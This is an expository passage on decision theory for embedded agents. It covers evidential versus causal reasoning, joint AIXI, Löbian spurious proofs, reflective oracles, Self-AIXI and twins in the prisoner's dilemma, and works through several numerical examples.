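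An evidential agent prefers not to look into the opaque box before choosing, even when looking is free. Once it knew the contents it would take both boxes, so it values looking at \$501,000 and not looking at \$990,000. An evidential agent also refuses to pet a kitten even when there is no doctor and it can do nothing about the parasite. In a one-step version of the problem, where every agent meets a kitten, it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2. A causal agent values them at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten.

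Philosophers have answered the kitten example with the *tickle defence*. An infected agent would first notice an urge to pet the kitten, and once it knows about the urge, petting the kitten gives it no further evidence about the parasite. The evidential agent can therefore pet the kitten. The defence works only if agents notice their own urges. It may also apply too broadly, because if Newcomb's predictor works from an inclination that the agent has noticed, the same reasoning leads the evidential agent to take both boxes.

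Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility the agent gets. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as the winning choices, and conclude that neither theory is satisfactory. At first sight this looks like a double standard, because agents who don't pet kittens are better off on average, just as agents who take one box are.

The two problems differ in what happens when the strategy changes. If an agent switches to taking one box, the predictor fills the box, but an agent that switches to petting kittens is as likely to be infected as before. Invariance therefore holds only in the second problem. Comparing whole strategies, with a system model that depends on the strategy where necessary, favours the winning choice in each problem, which is to take one box and to pet the kittens. A causal theorist can accept this as advice for someone who chooses a strategy before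 the prediction, but still deny that it applies to someone standing in front of the boxes.

Each theory also needs an input that its opponents find doubtful. Causal decision theory depends on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that we can replace any model with one that has a single hidden state and the same probabilities of actions and observations. Evidential agents behave the same in both models, but the causal agent behaves like an action-evidential one in the single-state model. Evidential agents need no causal model, but their joint model assigns probabilities to the actions they are still considering. Spohn and Levi think a deliberating agent cannot usefully have such probabilities.

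### Joint AIXI

AIXI updates its weights on possible environments by observations alone. Joint AIXI instead predicts actions and observations together with the universal distribution, then plans with the environment part of that distribution. If $\nu_i$ are the joint hypotheses and $w_i$ their initial weights, its prediction is

$$\xi(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{t-1}a_t)\,\nu_i(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{t-1}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{t-1}a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h_{t-1}a_t)}.$$

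The numerator contains the probability that hypothesis $i$ assigned to the agent's actions, including the one the agent is now considering. A hypothesis that predicted those actions well therefore gains weight, even if the observations have not favoured it. With the trainee's two hypotheses, this formula gives the deluded answer of 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as a kind of action-evidential agent, but a somewhat short-sighted one, since it plans ahead without conditioning on the actions it intends to take later.

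They then ask whether joint AIXI can learn a very simple environment, in which each observation is a copy of the action just taken. AIXI can learn it because its mixture includes the copying environment with a fixed positive weight, so the total probability it gives to a sequence of correct copies never falls below that weight. The probability of each new copy must therefore approach 1.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that its mixture gives to the correct copies falls to zero. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. The probability that the universal distribution gives to these repeated bits may not approach 1 if the other bits are chosen adversarially. No computer program could generate such a sequence.

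*Normalisation* removes the problem for this environment. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, so normalisation divides each one by their total. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised probability of the correct observation approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, for any sequence of actions, provided that the interaction never stops.

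The normalised probability of the correct copy approaches 1, so the probability of a wrong copy must become negligible. The probability that the interaction will stop therefore keeps the original probability of the correct copy from approaching 1. It is not known whether normalisation helps in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely.

The negative result also leaves open how joint AIXI would behave in practice. Joint AIXI chooses actions by maximising expected reward. This computation is harder than any in its hypotheses, so the hypotheses are not guaranteed to predict its actions well. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions and prove that the worst case is bad. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI's own strategy ever produces a misleading sequence, and it might not.

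A different mixture first extracts the environment part of each joint hypothesis and then averages these parts. Its weights depend on how well each hypothesis predicted the observations, given the actions, as in the Bayesian control rule. This mixture gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it. It therefore learns the copying environment whatever the actions are, without normalisation.

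## Agents that are part of the environment they model

The operator in the repair example stands beside the machine and sends it commands. Suppose the workshop replaces the operator with a controller board that is inside the machine, shares its power supply and follows the strategy "test, repair after red, run after green". Because the board is physically part of the system it predicts, all three premises that justified invariance can fail: isolation, a fixed function and independent randomness.

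### How a physical agent violates the premises

The environment can change the agent's decision rule. A faulty machine might send a voltage surge through the board and corrupt its memory, so that the board runs the machine after a red light. As when the engineer changed the operator's instructions, the action then depends on the hidden fault, and the board's records are wrong about how often such machines work.

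The hardware an agent computes with is also part of its environment. The board may warm the test device enough to affect the light, whichever action it calculates, just as the air conditioner's processor heats the room. The board also has limited memory, and an exact model of the machine would have to include the board and the model stored on it.

The world may also contain copies or predictors of the agent. A supplier who buys a board of the same type can run it to find out whether the workshop will test before deciding which machines to send. If both boards start their random number generators from the same value, even their random choices will match.

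*Embedded Agency* introduces these problems through two imaginary agents. Alexei, like the video game player in the earlier comparison with AIXI, can hold every possible game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, and she differs from Alexei in four ways: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These differences overlap. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and the link between a copy's behaviour and the agent's does not run through the channel between them.

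A further difficulty arises when a predictor announces its forecast, because the agent can then respond to it. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, every announced forecast is wrong. An agent that always does what it hears makes every forecast correct, so the predictor controls the agent by choosing which one to announce. Neither model is playable in Witsenhausen's sense, since the first has no solution and the second has several.

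In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a *space-time* theory of intelligence, with a series of models that embed the agent more and more deeply in the universe's computation. In the most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. If the universe can change the agent's bits in any way, the model implies almost nothing about what an intelligent agent will do after the first step.

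*Embedded Agency* objects instead that the space-time approach still relies on an agent separate from its environment. The approach defines an agent's intelligence in terms of a super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. This designer is the separate agent: its single action is to choose the initial bits, and everything that happens afterwards is the environment's response.

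### Reasoning about an action one will not take

An agent that models itself may be able to predict its own action. If the board is certain that it will repair the machine after a red light, then running the machine has probability 0, and the probability that the machine works given that the board runs it is 0/0, which is undefined. A separate system model would give this probability directly, but an agent whose only model covers everything, including itself, cannot get it from that model.

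Replacing conditional probability with logic makes the problem worse. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and chooses between a \$5 note and a \$10 note. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. An agent that searches for long enough will take the 5, even though this rule seems safe.

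Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose $S$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of $S$ is then true, because the agent gets 5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true, and the agent's logical system can prove this.
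4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of $S$ and takes the 5.

The agent rejects the 10 because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the 10. More reasoning would not correct the choice, since the proof contains no mistake.

Giving every action a small positive probability avoids the 0/0 that comes from conditioning on an action the agent never takes, but the resulting estimate may be misleading. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and takes the right one only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects the right path to go badly, because in its model only a broken agent goes that way. Deliberate random exploration gives better data, but it shows the effect of an unpredictable action rather than a regular habit. For example, a security guard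 who steals once at random might escape punishment, but an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire a guard disposed to steal.

### Why an ideal planner is missing from its own hypotheses

A Bayesian agent's learning problem is *realizable* if its prior assigns positive weight to the process that actually generates the agent's history. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a *grain of truth*.

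One part of the theory, a bound on prediction loss, holds even if every hypothesis is false. If a hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w$, the mixture gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. The mixture's total prediction loss, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, therefore exceeds the loss of $\nu$ by at most $\log(1/w)$. For a weight of 1/8, the excess is at most three bits, however long the sequence is.

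The agent's beliefs may still never settle. Suppose half of all machines are faulty, but an agent considers only the rates 0.3 and 0.7. Each faulty machine it observes multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each sound one divides them by 7/3. The log odds follow a symmetric random walk, so the agent becomes almost certain of one rate, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. *Embedded Agency* adds that estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes can also go wrong, and that all existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume realizability.

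AIXI violates this assumption whenever the world contains another AIXI. Its hypotheses are the environments that a program can approximate from below, but choosing the best action under a mixture of them is a harder computation. Leike proves that AIXI is not even *limit computable*, meaning no program can output a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choice. Approximations within a fixed distance of the best value are limit computable, but still too hard to compute to belong to the hypotheses. Finite resources create a similar problem, because a planner that simulates every program for a thousand steps needs far more than a thousand steps itself.

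Adding the missing strategy to an agent's hypotheses does not fix the problem. Suppose two agents play a game and we add the first agent's strategy to the second agent's hypotheses. This changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the required class of hypotheses as a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the agents that use it to plan. Having each agent simulate the other also fails, because the simulations never end.

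Realizability may be unrealistic for a lone agent but is at least consistent, whereas for several agents it can be contradictory. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who both play to win cannot both predict each other better than chance.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is a device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle for questions about programs cannot answer the same questions about programs that use the oracle. Those require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that *reflective oracles*, which avoid this hierarchy, exist. One can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program that uses the same oracle outputs 1 with probability greater than $q$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $q$ and no if it is below.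 If it is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's freedom to randomize prevents paradoxes. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the machine would output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, which the oracle achieves by answering yes half the time. Players of rock-paper-scissors avoid a similar contradiction by choosing each move with probability 1/3.

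If AIXI's hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle, the agent, called *reflective AIXI*, is also such a machine. Its hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other agents like it, and the agents learn to predict one another. Leike constructs a class of such hypotheses that is limit computable. He proves that agents using Thompson sampling over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment with several agents, without knowing the environment in advance. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI is easier to compute than AIXI, since a program can approximate it more closely the longer it runs.

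Reflective oracles solve the problem of mutual prediction but leave most of Emmy's other problems unsolved. The agents still have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such agents would treat improvements to themselves. Each agent's strategy is also still a fixed function, so the model cannot represent physical events that corrupt it, such as a voltage surge.

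A smaller defect of reflective oracles is that when a machine can run forever without giving an answer, the oracle may divide the missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which leaves this probability out. But all agents must then share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future.

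### Separate beliefs about oneself and the world

An agent that predicts its own behaviour needs a prior over strategies as well as environments. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed one such agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It updates a mixture $\xi$ of environments on observations and a separate mixture $\zeta$ of strategies on its own actions. Its prior weight for a strategy $\pi$ paired with an environment $\nu$ is the product $w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$.

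Instead of planning its whole life, Self-AIXI chooses only its next action and predicts that it will then continue as $\zeta$ describes:

$$a_{t+1} \in \arg\max_a \sum_o \xi(o \mid h_t, a)\,\big[r(o) + V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h_t a o)\big],$$

where $r(o)$ is the reward and $V_{\xi}^{\zeta}$ the value of continuing in this way. As the agent watches itself make improved choices, $\zeta$ comes to predict them, so that one step of planning builds on earlier planning. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches that of AIXI.

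The repair example shows how this can fail. Suppose the operator services many machines in turn. At first it expects to run or repair each one with probability 1/2, whatever the display shows, and it treats its habits after different displays as unrelated. Skipping the test then seems worth 6.5 and testing 6, so the operator skips the test. At step two it sees that running the machine is better than repairing it, so it runs the machine. After doing this repeatedly, it learns to predict that it will run the machine when it skips the test, and its estimate for skipping rises to 7. It has never seen itself respond to a light, so testing still seems worth 6. It therefore keeps skipping the test and never finds out that it would respond well and earn 7.56.

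Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but other cases need more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any fixed number of steps, there is a computable environment and a prior based on program length for which an agent that plans that many steps ahead never converges to the best strategy. This holds even if the prior contains a grain of truth. The result refutes a conjecture of Catt and colleagues that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause such failures. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes avoid the problem.

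### One prior over universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the two priors with one. A *universe* $\lambda$ is a probability distribution over whole histories, so it describes both the agent's actions and its observations. An *embedded Bayesian agent* gives each universe a weight $w(\lambda)$ and predicts with the mixture

$$\rho(h_t) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h_t).$$

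It updates the weights using its actions as well as its observations. It chooses actions by planning with the observation terms $\rho(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_{t+1})$, so it is an action-evidential agent, like joint AIXI. This planning again requires a mixture that gives every history a positive probability.

Each universe still splits into a strategy and an environment. If every universe gives all histories a positive probability, a prior over universes is the same as a joint prior over pairs $(\pi, \nu)$. The prior is *decoupled* if $w(\lambda) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every universe and *coupled* otherwise. The quantity

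$$\log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

measures the coupling of a single universe. Suppose an agent thinks that it and another agent will each either cooperate or defect. It gives probability 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. With decoupled beliefs, every case would have probability 0.25. The coupling, in bits, is 0.85 when the agents match and −2.32 when they don't. Embedded agents with a decoupled prior behave exactly like ordinary Bayesian agents, so any difference comes from the coupling.

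The main convergence theorem requires a grain of truth. Let $\lambda^*$ be the true universe, which combines the real environment with the strategy the agent actually follows. If there is a constant $C > 0$ such that

$$\rho(h) \ge C\,\lambda^*(h) \quad \text{for every history } h,$$

then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of the entire future approach the true probabilities. More precisely, the largest error in the probability of any future event goes to zero.

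The condition is demanding because the agent's strategy depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the true universe that the prior must cover. A reflective oracle makes it possible to build a prior that meets the condition, but Joint AIXI's prior is not guaranteed to meet it.

The theorem also does not cover actions the agent stops taking. In the corresponding notion of stable behaviour, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy must be a best response to its own mixture, and the mixture must give the correct probabilities for what actually happens. An agent can meet both requirements while holding a wrong belief about an action it never tries. For example, an operator convinced that a test would destroy the machine never runs the test and so never learns otherwise. When agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any combination of deterministic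 strategies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so the concept rules out very little. It is more informative in repeated games where the players see each other's moves and know the payoffs.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs to the first agent are as follows.

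| First agent | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its copy does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But two exact copies will do the same thing, so both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

Mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Suppose each agent assigns probability $1 - \varepsilon$ to both cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. Each agent expects a payoff of 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects, so it cooperates. In the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, its prediction is exactly right. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for agents who believe the two choices are independent.

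*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how agents could learn the first kind of belief. Two agents with identical programs play repeatedly and care only about the current round. At the start, each gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a strategy defects in the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does. Copies produce $k$ rounds of mutual defection with probability $m_k$, and independent players with probability $m_k^2$. The probability that the other is a copy is then

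$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

An agent's estimate of the probability that the other agent cooperates is $c_k$ higher if it cooperates itself than if it defects. This difference raises its expected payoff from cooperating by $2c_k$, while the act of cooperating lowers its payoff by 1, so the agent cooperates once $c_k$ is above 1/2.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k$ halves in each of the first four rounds. Then $c_k$ starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64 over those rounds, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. The outcome also depends on the prior. If at least one ninth of the prior belonged to strategies that always defect against a defector, $c_k$ would never exceed 1/2 and the agents would defect forever.

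An agent with separate priors can also cooperate if the environments it considers include one that copies its action. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other agent's choice, whereas the embedded agent believes that its choice is evidence of the other's. Since both agents cooperate, cooperation doesn't prove that an agent needs a single prior over universes.

We can also describe the situation as a failure of invariance. If a designer gives both twins a program that cooperates with probability $x$, and their coin tosses are independent, each twin's expected payoff is

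$$2x^2 + 3x(1-x) + (1-x)^2 = 1 + x,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. For a fixed opponent, the same agent would do best at $x = 0$. As in Newcomb's problem, a different strategy comes with a different environment, and evidential and causal theorists disagree here too.

### Where to draw the boundary

One reply to these problems is that the line between agent and environment is the modeller's choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops the related view that treating something as an agent is an optional perspective. An observer can explain the same robot's behaviour either by its internal mechanism or by a goal and a set of beliefs for which that behaviour would be optimal. Every system has at least a trivial explanation of the second kind, and usually several. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent, but on this view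 it is worth studying how a thermostat behaves as if it were one either way. The observer must still decide what counts as the system's inputs and outputs before the analysis starts.

Suppose an electronic thermostat turns on a heater when its sensor reads below 19 °C. It can run a simple program or an elaborate one, and the elaborate program heats the circuits enough to warm the sensor by one degree.

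If we draw the boundary around the program, the observation is the sensor reading. When the air is at 18.5 °C, the simple program receives 18.5 and turns the heater on, while the elaborate one receives 19.5 and leaves it off. The reading depends on which program is running, so invariance fails.

If we draw the boundary around the casing, the observation is the air temperature. The simple program now gives the decision rule "on below 19" and the elaborate one gives "on below 18". The room responds to the heater the same way under both programs, so one system model is enough, provided the device itself does not noticeably warm the room.

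We could also include the heater in the agent. Suppose it fails to ignite one time in ten. If the heater is outside the agent, the signal "on" produces heat with probability 0.9 in the system model. If the heater is inside, the decision rule has the agent produce heat with probability 0.9 when the air is cold. Every history has the same probability either way, but including the heater makes "always heat when the air is cold" look like an available strategy, although no program can carry it out with that heater.

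The modeller chooses the boundary, but whether invariance holds there depends on the thermostat and the room. A suitable boundary must also leave the agent with decision rules that someone can implement.

There is also a suitable boundary for exact twins. If we count both as one agent making one decision, this agent chooses whether each twin gets 2 or 1, and invariance holds again. The method works less well for an agent that is only similar to ours, because only part of its behaviour follows ours. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent's control over others should decrease as they become less similar to it, but leaves open how that would work.

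### Keeping the separation or giving it up

The simplest defence of the separation is that it is accurate enough. Suppose that, at every step and under every strategy considered, the system model's probability for any event involving the next observation is within $\delta$ of the true probability. Over $T$ steps, these errors can change the probability of any set of histories by at most $T\delta$, and an expected payoff by at most $T\delta$ times the range of possible payoffs. If heat from the controller board changes the probabilities by 0.001 in the repair example, the error in an expected payoff is at most 2 × 0.001 × 10.5 = 0.021. Testing is better than skipping by 0.56, so the best strategy stays the same.

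This defence works for small leaks but not for copies, because when an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, the probability that its copy cooperates rises from 0 to 1. The bound also doesn't cover damage to the agent's decision rule, because the agent then no longer follows the strategy whose value we calculated.

*Embedded Agency* accepts idealisations that nobody could run, as long as they help us understand real agents. Its objection to AIXI is that some of Emmy's problems differ in kind from the one AIXI solves, so a better approximation to AIXI would not solve them.

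*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends embedded agency as the basis for a theory of several interacting agents. Agents often resemble one another because they share an origin, such as common genes or the same underlying AI model, or because they have found similar solutions to similar tasks. A prior that favours short descriptions accounts for this resemblance automatically, because two identical agents take about half as much information to describe as two different ones. The paper proves that priors based on program length are always coupled, and that the coupling can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of strategy and environment. It also notes that a strongly coupled prior sometimes makes exactly the same predictions as its decoupled counterpart.

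This theory drops the assumption that the agent's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment. It keeps the product formula, and its ideal agent still plans by comparing every possible strategy against a set of observation probabilities. *Embedded Agency* notes that such comparisons are hard to avoid when we state a decision problem. To ask which agent would do well, we imagine replacing one agent with another, which already divides the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. Emmy cannot do this from inside the world, because she never observes how the world depends on which agent fills the hole.
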